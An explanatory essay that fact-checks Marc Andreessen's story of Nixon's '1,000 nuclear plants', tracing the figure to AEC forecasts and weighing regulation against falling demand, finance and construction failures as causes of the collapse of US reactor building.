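# Nixon's Project Independence, the 1,000 nuclear plants never built, and Marc Andreessen's case against AI regulation

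## What Nixon announced, and what Andreessen says he announced

Richard Nixon announced Project Independence on television on 7 November 1973. The plan was to make the United States able to meet its own energy needs by 1980. The country was about three weeks into an oil embargo. Arab producers had cut their output and stopped shipments to the United States over its support for Israel in that October's war, and Americans were heading into winter short of heating oil and gasoline. The plan missed its target, and in 1980 the country still imported more than a third of its oil.

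Fifty years later, Marc Andreessen has brought the programme to a new audience. He co-created Mosaic, one of the first widely used web browsers, co-founded Netscape, and now runs Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that backs AI companies. Andreessen says that Nixon planned 1,000 nuclear power plants and that regulators used the precautionary principle to stop them. This is roughly the idea that serious possible harm can justify restricting a technology before anyone has proved the harm. He argues that governments are about to make the same mistake with AI.

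Nixon wanted reactors built faster, but he did not call for 1,000 of them. That number almost certainly comes from a government forecast, and a forecast that proved wrong needs a different explanation from a plan that was never carried out.

In 1973 a single federal agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), both promoted nuclear power and licensed it. A utility needed a construction permit to build a reactor and a separate operating licence to run it, so it could spend years and hundreds of millions of dollars on a plant it did not yet have permission to switch on. Congress broke up the AEC in 1974, and in January 1975 its licensing and safety work passed to a new agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

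### The address of 7 November 1973

Very little of the speech is about nuclear power. Nixon (1973), in *Address given by Richard Nixon (7 November 1973)*, warned that petroleum supplies that winter would fall at least 10 and perhaps 17 per cent short of demand, and then listed six immediate steps. Power plants and factories that burned coal would have to keep burning it. Airlines would get less fuel. Households should turn their thermostats down by six degrees, and federal vehicles should keep to 50 miles per hour. Fifth, Nixon asked the AEC to speed up the licensing and construction of nuclear plants, so that bringing one on line would take six years instead of ten. The sixth step asked governors and mayors to do their part.

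Nuclear power comes up once more, in Nixon's list of national assets: half the world's known coal, large untapped reserves of natural gas, "the most advanced nuclear technology known to man", offshore oil and oil shale. He also invoked the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, but as a model of national effort alongside the Apollo moon landings. The laws he pressed Congress to pass concerned the Alaska oil pipeline, natural gas production, surface coal mining and the organisation of the government's energy agencies. The address mentions neither a number of reactors nor the year 2000.

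Nixon pledged that by 1980 the country would be able "to meet America's energy needs from America's own energy resources". This would make the country independent of foreign energy, but it would still use oil, and Nixon wanted to pump more of it from Alaska and from the Navy's reserves in California.

New reactors could have done little for that goal. Even if the AEC had granted the request in full immediately, a plant begun the day after the speech would have started up in November 1979, and one begun in 1975 would have missed the deadline. Any nuclear contribution by 1980 had to come almost entirely from plants that utilities had already ordered.

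Nixon went back on television eighteen days later. That second speech, *Address by Richard Nixon on the National Energy Policy (25 November 1973)* (Nixon, 1973), described Project Independence as "a series of plans and goals" and did not mention nuclear power. Most of it concerned closing filling stations on Sundays, a national speed limit and ornamental lighting.

Nixon had been more enthusiastic about reactors in the spring, before the embargo. On 18 April, Nixon (1973), in *Special Message to the Congress on Energy Policy*, told Congress that the country's demand for energy had outrun its supply. *Why did Richard Nixon so strongly endorse nuclear energy in April 1973?*, a post on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, counts thirty uses of the word "nuclear" in the message and a section of nearly 800 words on the subject. That section presented nuclear energy as the major alternative to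 fossil fuels for the rest of the century. Nixon included an estimate that reactors would supply more than a quarter of US electricity by 1985 and over half by 2000. This is about as close as he came to the claim that Andreessen attributes to him, but it is an expected share of electricity, not a number of plants to build. His energy message of January 1974, which led with emergency powers over fuel use, looser clean-air rules and a tax on windfall profits, also set no target of 1,000 reactors.

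Nixon had resigned by the time officials worked out what Project Independence might involve. The Federal Energy Administration published its *Project Independence Report* in November 1974. Its analysts expected nuclear plants to supply about 30 per cent of US electricity in 1985, from about 200 gigawatts (GW) of capacity. A gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly the output of one large reactor, so this meant around 200 reactors. The report noted that its figure was lower than many others at the time, because utilities were already deferring plants and running into construction delays. Two months later, President Gerald Ford spoke in his State of the Union address of 200 major nuclear power plants within ten years. Ford came closer than any other president of the period to setting a target for the number of reactors.

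### Where the thousand comes from

The AEC regularly published forecasts of nuclear growth in its WASH-1139 series. The 1972 edition put US nuclear capacity in the year 2000 at about 1,200 GW, and the 1974 edition gave scenarios ranging from roughly 850 GW to roughly 1,400 GW. At about a gigawatt per reactor, "1,000 reactors by 2000" is a natural summary of these forecasts, which are the most likely source of the figure. Older copies of Wikipedia's article on Project Independence attribute the call for 1,000 plants to Nixon, and later copies do not. This suggests how an agency's projection could have turned into a president's order, though it is not evidence about what happened in 1973.

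Utilities, rather than the AEC, built commercial power stations. Most utilities were investor-owned companies spending borrowed money, and each decided for itself whether it needed a plant. For the years just ahead, the AEC's forecasters could count the reactors that utilities had on order. For the 1990s, they had to assume how fast electricity use would grow and how much of the growth would go to nuclear. Nobody had chosen sites for those later plants, voted money for them or signed a contract. France's Messmer Plan of 1974, by contrast, was a construction programme, with a state-owned utility placing the orders. If such a programme falls short, somebody has failed to do what they undertook to do, whereas a forecast can fall short simply because the forecasters were wrong about demand.

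The electricity figures give a sense of the scale. In 2002 the United States had 98 GW of reactors, and they generated 780 terawatt-hours (TWh; a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours), about 20 per cent of the country's electricity. National output was therefore around 3,900 TWh. Running flat out for all 8,760 hours of the year, 98 GW would have made 858 TWh, so the fleet's capacity factor, the share of its full-power output that it really produced, was about 91 per cent. Now scale up:

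1,000 GW × 8,760 hours × 0.91 ≈ 7,970 TWh

That is about twice the electricity the country generated from all sources in 2002. But nobody in 1973 expected a capacity factor of 91 per cent, given reactors' record up to then. Reactors in the mid-1970s ran at closer to 55 per cent, and at that rate 1,000 GW would generate about 4,800 TWh a year, still a quarter more than the 2002 total.

Andreessen sometimes adds that the cars would have been electric too. Americans drove a little under 3 trillion miles in 2002. An electric car uses roughly 0.3 kilowatt-hours a mile, so electric cars would have needed about 860 TWh to cover that distance. At the 1970s capacity factor, that would have used up just about all of the surplus. At the modern capacity factor, more than 3,000 TWh would still have been left over, even with every coal, gas and hydroelectric plant in the country shut.

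The forecast was reasonable at the time. US electricity use had been growing by about 7 per cent a year, which doubles it every decade. At that pace, it would have risen from roughly 1,900 TWh in 1973 to more than 11,000 TWh in 2000, and 1,200 GW of reactors running at 55 per cent would have supplied about half of it. That closely matches the estimate in Nixon's April message. The famous number therefore depended heavily on the assumption that demand would keep growing at the same rate, which it did not.

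### Andreessen's versions

Andreessen's best-known essay on AI, *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023), does not make the nuclear argument that people often credit to it. Andreessen mentions plutonium, Robert Oppenheimer and nuclear weapons, and complains about people who take "a precautionary stance" towards AI, but he does not mention Project Independence, civilian nuclear power or the NRC. His historical example of regulation gone wrong is banking reform after 2008.

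Andreessen told the Nixon story a few months later, in two versions. In October, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) described Project Independence as Nixon's 1973 call for "the construction of 1,000 nuclear power plants" by 2000. Much further down, in a list of enemies, it blamed the failure to build them on the precautionary principle, which it said opponents of civilian nuclear power had invented to prevent large-scale deployment. The manifesto did not name the NRC.

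Andreessen had told the story differently that September in a podcast interview, Huberman Lab's *Marc Andreessen*. In that version, the plan dates from 1971, the 1,000 plants were due by 1980, and the aim was to get the country "completely off of oil", including by switching to electric cars. He also mentions the precautionary principle there, but he says that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the NRC stopped the plan, and that Nixon created both agencies.

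The version of Andreessen's account that circulated in June 2026 is second-hand. Rational Political Positions' blog entry *Terrifying an entire generation with the illusion of scarcity* (2026) copies a social media post that mixes quotations from Andreessen with the poster's own commentary. The quotations come from his interview with the podcaster Joe Rogan, which Andreessen and Rogan published on the a16z site on 20 May as *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America* (2026). The poster, not Andreessen, wrote some of the most quotable lines, such as the one about drowning nuclear energy "in paperwork".

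| Version | Date of the plan | Plants and deadline | What stopped them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen, AI essay, June 2023 | not mentioned | not mentioned | not mentioned |
| Andreessen, manifesto, October 2023 | 1973 | 1,000 by 2000 | the precautionary principle |
| Huberman Lab, 2023 | 1971 | 1,000 by 1980 | the EPA and the NRC, with the precautionary principle behind them |
| Rational Political Positions, quoting the Rogan interview, 2026 | "the 1970s" | 1,000 by 2000 | the NRC |

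The manifesto gets the year right but the content wrong, and the Huberman version gets both wrong. The Huberman deadline was also impossible, because the country had about 40 working reactors at the end of 1973 and would have had to finish more than two a week for seven years to reach 1,000 by the end of 1980. The 1971 date may come from confusion with *Special Message to the Congress on Energy Resources* (Nixon, 1971), delivered that June. The Nixon Foundation also says that Nixon ordered the launch of the first American breeder reactor project in the spring of 1971. A breeder reactor makes more fuel than it uses. Neither of the November 1973 addresses mentions electric cars.

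In the Rogan interview, Andreessen asks how many of the thousand plants were built and answers that it "rounds to zero". There was no list of a thousand plants to count against. The country got about a tenth of what the AEC had forecast, and more than half of the reactors running in 2002 had started up after Nixon's speech. Andreessen's claims about the NRC also vary. On the Huberman podcast he says the agency authorised no new *plant* for 40 years, but in the Rogan quotations he says it approved no new plant *design* for 40 years, which would need different evidence.

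An article published by Andreessen's firm, a16z, gives a milder account. It repeats that Project Independence aimed at 1,000 reactors by 2000, but attributes the success or failure of nuclear power largely to "project management, financing, and policy".

Andreessen could drop Nixon's 1,000 plants and still ask why the country built far less nuclear capacity than forecast. The agency in charge of nuclear power expected around 1,000 GW by the end of the century and the president wanted plants finished faster, but the country ended up with 98 GW.

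### Who created the NRC

In the story, the president who ordered the plants also created the agency that killed them. That irony depends on Nixon having created the NRC. The story is right that Nixon set up the EPA, in December 1970, but the EPA does not license reactors. Congress created the NRC through the Energy Reorganization Act, which Ford signed on 11 October 1974, two months after Nixon resigned, so the "same pen" in the June 2026 post is wrong.

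Nixon has some claim to the idea. In June 1973, according to a history by Alice Buck quoted on the free-market energy blog MasterResource, he asked Congress to replace the AEC with two agencies. An Energy Research and Development Administration would develop fossil, nuclear and new sources of energy, and a separate Nuclear Energy Commission would handle licensing. He asked for the energy development agency again in the November address. Congress kept the basic division but renamed the licensing body.

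Nuclear plants already needed a federal licence before the reorganisation. The NRC opened in January 1975 with the AEC's regulatory staff, rulebook, pending applications and two-step licence. It did not take over the AEC's other job of promoting nuclear power, which critics thought no safety regulator should have. The ten-year wait that Nixon complained of in November 1973 had built up under the AEC, more than a year before the NRC existed.

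## The case that regulation stopped the plants

Regulators hardly ever refused to license a power reactor. The serious case against them is that they could stop one without refusing it. A utility could get a construction permit, pour the concrete and still be unable to afford to finish the plant. Andreessen's argument is better in this form because it no longer depends on Nixon's thousand plants or on who founded the NRC, and there is plenty of evidence for it from the construction sites of the 1970s.

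### How a permit holder runs out of money

The rules for a nuclear plant could change while it was being built. The AEC, and later the NRC, granted construction permits based on preliminary designs, and engineers were often still finishing the drawings when crews poured the foundations. If the regulator issued a new requirement on fire barriers or earthquakes in the fifth year of construction, the utility usually had to meet it before it could get an operating licence.

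The number of "regulatory guides" on acceptable design and construction rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978, according to *Power Plant Cost Escalation* (1981), the standard account by Charles Komanoff, an energy economist who then opposed nuclear power. *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023), an essay from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, quotes his description of the effect on site. Crews altered or tore out finished work, which disturbed the systems around it. Changes to the order of work disrupted equipment deliveries. Because nobody knew how much work there would be, much of it was done under cost-plus contracts, which paid contractors their costs plus a fee and gave them little reason to economise.

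In *Costs of Nuclear Power Plants*, a chapter of his 1990 book *The Nuclear Energy Option*, the physicist Bernard Cohen, who wrote in defence of nuclear power, describes two pipes that turn out to need the same space. On an ordinary site the supervisor would move one of them a few inches, but on a nuclear site that was a serious violation. The supervisor had to ask the engineers at head office, who reran their calculations for vibration and earthquakes while the pipefitters and welders stood about for hours. Builders also installed equipment that no rule required, because they were guessing what the next rule would require.

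Delay costs money even if nobody rebuilds anything. Suppose a plant needs $1 billion of labour and materials, and the utility borrows that sum evenly over the construction period at 10 per cent interest. If construction takes six years, the utility owes about $1.35 billion on the day the plant opens. If it takes twelve, the utility owes about $1.87 billion. Hold-ups near the end are the most expensive, because by then the utility has borrowed nearly everything. Two idle years at the end of the six-year project would add about $280 million to the debt.

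Komanoff (1985), in *Dismal Science Meets Dismal Subject*, warned against making too much of such sums. He pointed out that, at 10 per cent interest, customers are no worse off paying $3.3 billion for a reactor next year than $3 billion now. This may not help a utility that has to raise the cash, but it means delay explains less of the real increase in cost than the headline figures suggest.

Public hearings let opponents delay plants. According to Cohen, opponents of the Shoreham plant on Long Island held up its construction permit for three years, partly by reading newspaper articles aloud at the hearings. After the utility finished the plant, the county refused to take part in the evacuation exercises that the NRC required. The NRC eventually licensed Shoreham anyway, but New York State then arranged to buy it for a dollar and dismantle it. State and local politicians, with the help of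 an NRC rule, kept the plant shut.

### Calvert Cliffs and the radiation rules

Nixon signed the National Environmental Policy Act on 1 January 1970. It required federal agencies to weigh the environmental effects of their major decisions, but the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) read it narrowly. The AEC's hearing boards would consider effects other than radiation only if somebody raised them, and would defer to other agencies on matters such as water quality. In July 1971, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC had to weigh the environmental effects of every plant itself, including plants already under construction.

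The AEC rewrote its rules instead of appealing, and licensing slowed badly for more than a year while its staff learned to write environmental reviews. In *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, Pielke cites a count of 88 reactors affected at some stage between application and operation. The irony Andreessen sees in Nixon's role fits the law requiring those reviews better than it fits the NRC, because Nixon did sign that law.

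The Calvert Cliffs ruling is good evidence that regulation delayed plants, but weak evidence that it followed the precautionary principle. The court told the AEC to study harm and weigh it against the benefits, not to block plants until someone had proved them safe. The backlog also cleared. *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6* (Will Davis, 2019) recounts from the agency's last industry report that by late 1974 the AEC had cut its review of a construction permit application to 19 months, and that it issued 13 operating licences in ten months of that year. The Calvert Cliffs plant opened in 1975 and still runs. Environmental disputes continued to delay individual plants. By Cohen's account, Seabrook in New Hampshire lost two years to an argument about warm water flowing into the Atlantic. The EPA had to approve Seabrook's cooling system, so this is about the best support there is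 for the version of the story in which Andreessen blames the EPA.

The radiation rules are a different complaint. They rest on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that the risk of cancer rises in proportion to dose, starting from zero. With the usual estimate of about 5 per cent per sievert (the unit of dose, weighted for biological harm), the model gives

extra cancer deaths ≈ 0.05 × total dose to the population in sieverts

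If a million people each receive 0.01 millisieverts of radiation, roughly what an American gets from natural sources in a day, their combined dose is 10 sieverts, and the linear no-threshold model predicts half a death. If radiation is harmless below some threshold, and this dose is below it, the correct number of deaths is zero.

If every dose does some harm, staying under a legal limit is not enough, so a plant's operator must also keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA. McEntush (2023), in *How to Scale Nuclear Power*, the article from Andreessen's firm, objects that nobody has clearly defined "reasonably" and that we do not treat air travel or living at high altitude this way. For routine releases from power plants, though, the NRC set a threshold in 1975. A utility had to add equipment if it would reduce the dose to the surrounding population for less than $1,000 per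 person-rem. A rem is a hundredth of a sievert, so at a 5 per cent risk of death per sievert this comes to $2 million per death avoided. Whether or not that figure was too high, it limited how far a utility had to go in reducing doses.

The bigger difficulty is that the expensive changes of the 1970s were mostly meant to guard against accidents. Komanoff lists pipe restraints, stronger structures for earthquakes, fire barriers, and shields against fragments flying off broken machinery. An engineer who thought small doses of radiation harmless would still want most of these, or at least would not object to them for that reason. A different radiation model would have altered estimates of how many people an accident might kill, but it would not have reversed these design changes.

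### Dividing up the blame

Komanoff compared 46 reactors finished between 1971 and 1978 with 116 coal-fired units from about the same years. He adjusted the costs for construction prices, excluded interest, and used regression to estimate how cost varied with several factors at once, including a plant's size, location and designer, and how much nuclear capacity the country already had. Reactors cost 5% more to build than coal plants in 1971 and 50% more in 1978. Costs rose with total nuclear capacity. Komanoff attributed this to regulation, reasoning that more reactors exposed the public to more risk and that regulators tightened the rules to compensate.

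Komanoff did not put a percentage on this. In 1981 The Christian Science Monitor's *King Coal* reported his view that safety requirements were the main reason for nuclear power's rising cost, and by 1985 he was also blaming the industry's failure to manage construction under the stricter rules. His regression cannot separate the two causes. Total capacity only went up during the 1970s, so anything else that got steadily worse, such as a shortage of good welders, could produce the same result. Phung's 1987 report for Oak Ridge National Laboratory, *Theory and Evidence for Using the Economy-of-Scale Law in Power Plant Economics*, noted that Komanoff had left out the cost of retrofitting older plants. Including it would have made the early reactors look less cheap.

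Cohen makes the boldest claim, that regulation quadrupled the cost of a reactor, apart from inflation. He reaches this figure by multiplying two doublings. From 1971 to 1980, the time needed to build a plant rose from 7 years to 12, which he says roughly doubled the final cost. The inflation-adjusted overnight cost also roughly doubled over the same period. He attributes both increases entirely to tighter rules.

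That attributes too much to regulation, because the cost of a long schedule also depends on inflation and interest rates, which were rising too. In the engineering estimates Cohen uses, inflation and interest multiplied the cost of a plant begun in the mid-1970s by 2.1, assuming ten years' construction and 7 per cent inflation. For a plant begun in 1980, the multiplier was 3.2, assuming twelve years and 12 per cent. Regulators were partly responsible for the two extra years, but not for the higher inflation.

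One comparison in Cohen's own data also complicates his case. United Engineers, which made the estimates for the Department of Energy, priced a typical nuclear project and a "best experience" one, based on the few plants with the lowest costs. Between 1976 and 1988 the typical project's cost, without interest, rose 13.6 per cent a year, or by a factor of about 4.6. The best-experience cost rose 8.4 per cent a year, or by a factor of 2.6, and the cost of coal plants rose by a factor of 2.4. In 1987 labour cost $1,520 per kilowatt at the typical project and $660 at the best ones, and the gap was widest in field supervision.

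All these builders had the same regulator, the NRC. Cohen accepts that the best projects avoided the explosion in labour costs, and he explains this by arguing that rule changes did the most damage to plants already under construction. That may well be part of the reason, since a change costs less before the concrete sets than after. But much of the difference could still be that some companies were better at building reactors.

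The most careful attempt is *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, *Joule*, 2020). It uses the same series of estimates as Cohen and splits the cost of one standard Westinghouse plant into 61 items. Indirect costs accounted for 72 per cent of the increase between 1976 and 1987. Pielke describes these as largely the cost of meeting new requirements. Some were, but the category also includes temporary buildings, payroll taxes and ordinary supervision, so the 72 per cent figure does not measure the cost of regulation.

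To get closer to the causes, the team tracked the direct costs of one structure, the airtight containment building around the reactor, from 1976 to 2017. They attributed about 30 per cent of the increase to interruptions for safety inspection and supervision. About 40 per cent came from crews working more slowly for other reasons, such as poor morale and missing tools, and about 30 per cent from research and development, including a new design with much thicker steel. IFP wrongly applies the safety figure to the cost of whole plants between 1976 and 1988. The containment building made up only 3 to 4 per cent of a plant's cost, and most of its cost increase came after 1987.

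Even for that one building, the categories overlap. Eash-Gates and colleagues used engineering judgement to assign the causes, counted some of the slowdown from quality-assurance rules as research and development, and acknowledged that regulation could have contributed to the poor morale. The categories also overlap in a 1980 survey of building workers that IFP cites. Workers lost 11 hours a week waiting for materials and tools, 8 to crowding and coordination with other crews, and 5.75 to redoing work. Rework took the least time, but a rule change that forces rework also disrupts deliveries and puts crews in each other's way.

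Safety rules clearly raised costs substantially, and changing them halfway through construction was an expensive way to impose them. The studies do not show that reactors would have stayed cheap under the 1971 rules, or that the country could have done without the changes. Cohen thinks that, apart from Three Mile Island, no new technical finding justified them. IFP agrees with much of his account of costs, but points out that early designers had not considered earthquakes at all until a utility proposed a plant near the San Andreas fault. Pielke proposes a modest remedy that a government could adopt while keeping a strict regulator. The NRC would have to find a substantial hazard before it changed the design of a plant under construction.

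### Forty years without a new plant?

Andreessen told Huberman that the NRC did not authorise a new plant for 40 years, but it issued nine construction permits in 1975, its first year.

| Year | Reactors given construction permits | Of these, later finished |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 9 | 8 |
| 1976 | 9 | 6 |
| 1977 | 15 | 4 |
| 1978 | 13 | 1 |
| 1979 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 48 | 19 |

The NRC also gave full-power operating licences to nearly 70 reactors between 1975 and 1996, most of which had begun with AEC permits. The country had only 55 working reactors at the end of 1974, so the NRC licensed more than half of the American nuclear fleet, contrary to the claim that it approved nothing.

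After January 1979 the NRC did not authorise the construction of another power reactor until February 2012, when it licensed Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia. For most of those 33 years, however, it had nothing to approve. Utilities ordered no reactors after 1978, and Lucas Davis, an economist at Berkeley, dates the next application to September 2007. The version in the Rogan interview, that the NRC approved no new *design* for 40 years, is also wrong. The NRC certified two in 1997, General Electric's Advanced Boiling Water Reactor and Combustion Engineering's System 80+, though no American utility built either.

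Defenders of the regulatory case can reasonably reply that a licence that costs too much is still an obstacle. If rules make an approved plant uneconomic and the utility cancels it, the regulator's record still shows an approval. Utilities gave up on 29 of the 48 reactors in the table after the NRC had approved them. If companies stopped applying because they had seen what happened to those 29, the shortage of applications is also part of the harm regulation did.

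The logic is right, so counting licences cannot show whether the NRC stopped the plants. A utility that cancels a plant because of regulation leaves the same record as one that cancels because it no longer needs the electricity. Telling the two apart requires evidence about costs and the utilities' reasons, and the cost studies support the view that regulation was one large cause among several.

### Licensed after 2007 and mostly never built

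Record gas prices, new subsidies and the prospect of limits on carbon dioxide led utilities to seek new reactors again. Lucas Davis counts 16 applications for 24 reactors in about a year. The NRC went on to license 14 reactors at eight sites, but companies began building only four. The owners of V.C. Summer in South Carolina abandoned two of them in 2017, after spending $9 billion. Georgia Power and its partners finished the other two, Vogtle 3 and 4, in 2023 and 2024.

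Those ten are a useful test because their owners had permission and had not yet suffered any disruption on site. Gas prices fell as fracking spread, and Congress never passed the carbon limits. In March 2017 Westinghouse, which had designed six of the ten, filed for bankruptcy over its losses at Vogtle and Summer, and within months Duke Energy moved to cancel its two-reactor Lee project in South Carolina. The NRC bears some responsibility at one site, in Levy County, Florida. In 2013 Duke ended its contract to build two reactors there, citing NRC licensing delays and a change in state law on recovering costs from customers. The NRC issued the licences in 2016, eight years after the application, and by then Duke no longer wanted to build.

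Regulation also played a part at the sites where work began. In 2009, seven years after Westinghouse applied for approval of its AP1000 reactor design, the NRC required the company to redesign the reactor's containment to withstand an aircraft strike. IFP reports that the change has been partly blamed for delays at both Vogtle and Summer.

McEntush blames the builders as well as policy. Westinghouse started construction at Vogtle before it had finished the design, and it misjudged both how long prefabricated parts would take and regulatory hurdles it already knew about. The crews were also inexperienced. McEntush's example of a well-run project is Palo Verde in Arizona, whose builders took 12 years and spent around $3,000 per kilowatt in today's money. The NRC issued the plant's three construction permits in 1976, and work continued without interruption through the Three Mile Island accident.

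### The order of May 2025

President Donald Trump made the regulatory case official on 23 May 2025, in an executive order on reforming the NRC that gives a more accurate history than Andreessen does. Trump stated that between 1954 and 1978 the country authorised 133 reactors that companies later completed, and that only two of those authorised since then had entered commercial operation. This is correct but omits the decades in which nobody applied. He blamed the NRC for billing applicants by the hour and for trying to protect Americans from the most remote risks, and he criticised the linear no-threshold model as unscientific. He ordered the NRC to reconsider both that model and ALARA, to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months, and to finish rewriting its rules by November 2026.

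*Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025), a report from the AI Now Institute, answers that nobody has a well-researched and tested replacement for the radiation rules, and that the changes make the regulator less independent. It attributes much of the pressure for these changes to AI companies that want electricity sooner than anyone can safely build reactors.

The 18-month limit is a smaller change than it sounds. The AEC had cut its construction permit reviews to 19 months by 1974. Will Davis notes that utilities deferred 70 reactors that year because of falling demand and trouble raising money.

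Approvals have come faster since the order. In March 2026 the NRC gave TerraPower, a company founded by Bill Gates, a construction permit for a 345-megawatt reactor in Wyoming, just under two years after it applied. In January Energy Secretary Chris Wright had dropped ALARA from his department's own rules, which do not cover commercial plants.

Large reactors are a harder test, because somebody has to commit billions of dollars to each one. In October 2025 the government and the owners of Westinghouse announced a partnership to build at least $80 billion worth of reactors, but that is a financing plan rather than a utility's order. *Financing the Nuclear Future*, which postdates the completion of Vogtle 4, counts more than 60 reactors under construction worldwide and none in the United States. Komanoff has changed sides and now wants more reactors. In *Nuclear Power*, Komanoff (2026) forecasts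 that new American reactors will average $8,200 per kilowatt or less before interest, about half of what Vogtle 3 and 4 cost. Although he documented the regulatory guides of the 1970s, he blames Vogtle's cost on Georgia Power's management.

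## The case that demand, finance and construction failures stopped the plants

American utilities ordered 80 reactors in 1972 and 1973, but only seven in 1975 and 1976. Historians and energy economists who study this collapse accept that safety rules raised costs, but they put more weight on customers using less electricity than expected, lenders charging more, and companies being bad at building reactors.

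### Orders and cancellations, year by year

The counts below come from the *Annual Energy Review 2003*, a yearbook from the Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics agency. An order means a utility had committed to buying the reactor and its steam equipment.

| Year | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 7 | 0 | |
| 1966 | 20 | 0 | |
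| 1967 | 29 | 0 | |
| 1968 | 16 | 0 | |
| 1969 | 9 | 0 | |
| 1970 | 14 | 0 | |
| 1971 | 21 | 0 | Calvert Cliffs ruling, July |
| 1972 | 38 | 7 | |
| 1973 | 42 | 0 | Oil embargo, October |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 | |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 | NRC opens, January |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 | |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 | |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 | |
| 1979 | 0 | 6 | Three Mile Island, March |
| 1980 | 0 | 15 | |
| 1981 | 0 | 9 | |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 | |
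| 1983 | 0 | 6 | |

The Three Mile Island accident cannot explain why reactor orders fell, because utilities had placed only 13 in the four years before it. Hultman and Koomey (2013) point out that 40 per cent of all US cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident. The NRC did not start the slump either, because the 70 deferrals of 1974, along with nine cancellations, came at least three months before it opened. Davis concludes that the American build ended in 1974. Utilities later cancelled all 41 reactors they ordered from that year onwards.

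The timing does not rule out AEC regulation as a cause, because the agency had been tightening its rules since 1971. Utilities still ordered 80 reactors in the two years after that, so they evidently did not think the new rules made nuclear power a bad investment. But they may have been wrong, because in 1973 they had only estimates of what the reactors would cost.

### Demand

The rapid growth in electricity use behind the AEC's forecasts lasted from 1953 to 1973, according to Bodansky's *Nuclear Power Development* (2004). Use fell by 0.4 per cent in 1974 and then grew by about 2.7 per cent a year until 2000. The embargo that prompted Project Independence was partly responsible, since it raised the price of utilities' fuel and helped to bring on a recession. Richard Hirsh, a historian of the electricity industry, argues that the trouble began earlier. Power-station technology had largely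 stopped improving by the late 1960s, in his account, so utilities could no longer cut prices, as they had for decades, by building bigger and more efficient plants.

Utilities were slow to lower their forecasts of demand growth. The Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983) collects the forecasts of summer peak demand growth made by their nine regional planning councils. In 1972 the forecasts ranged from 7.7 to 9.9 per cent a year. They still ranged from 4.9 to 7.3 per cent in 1976, and did not fall to 1.8 to 4.2 per cent until 1981.

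Over the decade it took to build a reactor, a utility with 10 GW of plant would need nearly 10 GW more if demand grew at 7 per cent a year, but only about 3 GW more at 2.7 per cent. If it had planned for the higher rate, it could drop two-thirds of its new plants.

Slower demand also accounts for most of the missing thousand reactors. The AEC's 1,200 GW would have met about half of demand in 2000 at the old growth rate, but the country generated only about 3,800 TWh that year. To supply half of that at the 1970s capacity factor, it would have needed

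1,900 TWh ÷ (8,760 hours × 0.55) ≈ 394 GW

At the 88 per cent capacity factor that reactors had reached by 2000, about 250 GW would have been enough. Even if nuclear power had won the full share that the AEC expected, at least 800 of the 1,200 GW would have had no customers. Other causes, including regulation, must account for the remaining gap of roughly 150 to 300 GW between the 250 to 400 GW that would have had customers and the 98 GW that the country had.

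This calculation simplifies by treating demand as independent of the cost of reactors. Cheaper nuclear power would have encouraged people to use more electricity, perhaps in the electric cars that Andreessen has in mind. But even if electricity use had risen in inverse proportion to price, prices would have needed to fall by about two-thirds to bring demand up to the old trend, and power stations account for only part of an electricity bill.

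Demand does not explain why utilities cancelled nuclear plants in particular. Between 1972 and 1982 they cancelled 100 reactors (110 GW) but only 39 fossil-fuel units (23 GW). A reactor cost more and took longer to build, so cancelling one saved more money.

### Finance

By 1980 investor-owned utilities were raising 53 per cent of their capital from outside investors, up from 30 per cent in 1965. Over the same period the average yield on new A-rated utility bonds rose from 4.7 to 13.4 per cent.

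Return to the example of a utility that borrows $1 billion evenly over the construction period. With *T* years of construction and an interest rate of *r*, its debt on opening day is

$1 billion × ((1 + *r*)^*T* − 1) ÷ (*T* × ln(1 + *r*))

For plants begun in 1974 and 1975, utilities expected construction to take 68 months on average. It took 132 months, according to the Energy Information Administration's *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs* (1986). Combining those schedules with the two bond yields gives four results:

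| Interest rate | Built in 68 months | Built in 132 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4.7% (1965) | $1.14 billion | $1.30 billion |
| 13.4% (1980) | $1.46 billion | $2.16 billion |

The same delay adds about $160 million at the 1965 rate and about $700 million at the 1980 rate. More than half of the total increase comes from the combination of the delay and the higher rate, so it can't be divided cleanly between whoever caused the delay and whoever raised interest rates.

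High interest rates partly reflected inflation, which meant the utilities would repay their loans in cheaper dollars. The real interest rate on reactor construction was negative in five of the years between 1971 and 1981. The 1986 study found that extra land, labour, materials and equipment made up about three-quarters of the real increase in reactor costs. Finance therefore explains why utilities ran short of cash better than it explains why reactors became expensive.

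State commissions made the shortage worse. They set the prices investor-owned utilities could charge and generally did not let a utility earn cash on a plant until it was producing electricity. They were also slow to approve price rises, and consumer groups pressed them to hold bills down. By 1980 the average utility's shares sold for 70 per cent of the book value of its assets, down from 230 per cent in 1965. Selling new shares at that price to pay for a reactor diluted the existing owners' stake.

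Cancelling a plant could even be attractive, because a utility that deferred one had to wait to recover its spending. Most commissions let a utility recover what it had spent on an abandoned plant from customers over several years, though usually without a return on the unpaid balance.

Some commissions became stricter in the 1980s and refused to let utilities charge customers for spending they judged imprudent. New York's commission disallowed about $1.4 billion of the cost of Shoreham. New Hampshire barred its largest utility from charging customers for Seabrook during construction, and the company went bankrupt in 1988. These commissions were regulators too, but they were protecting customers from high bills, not applying the precautionary principle.

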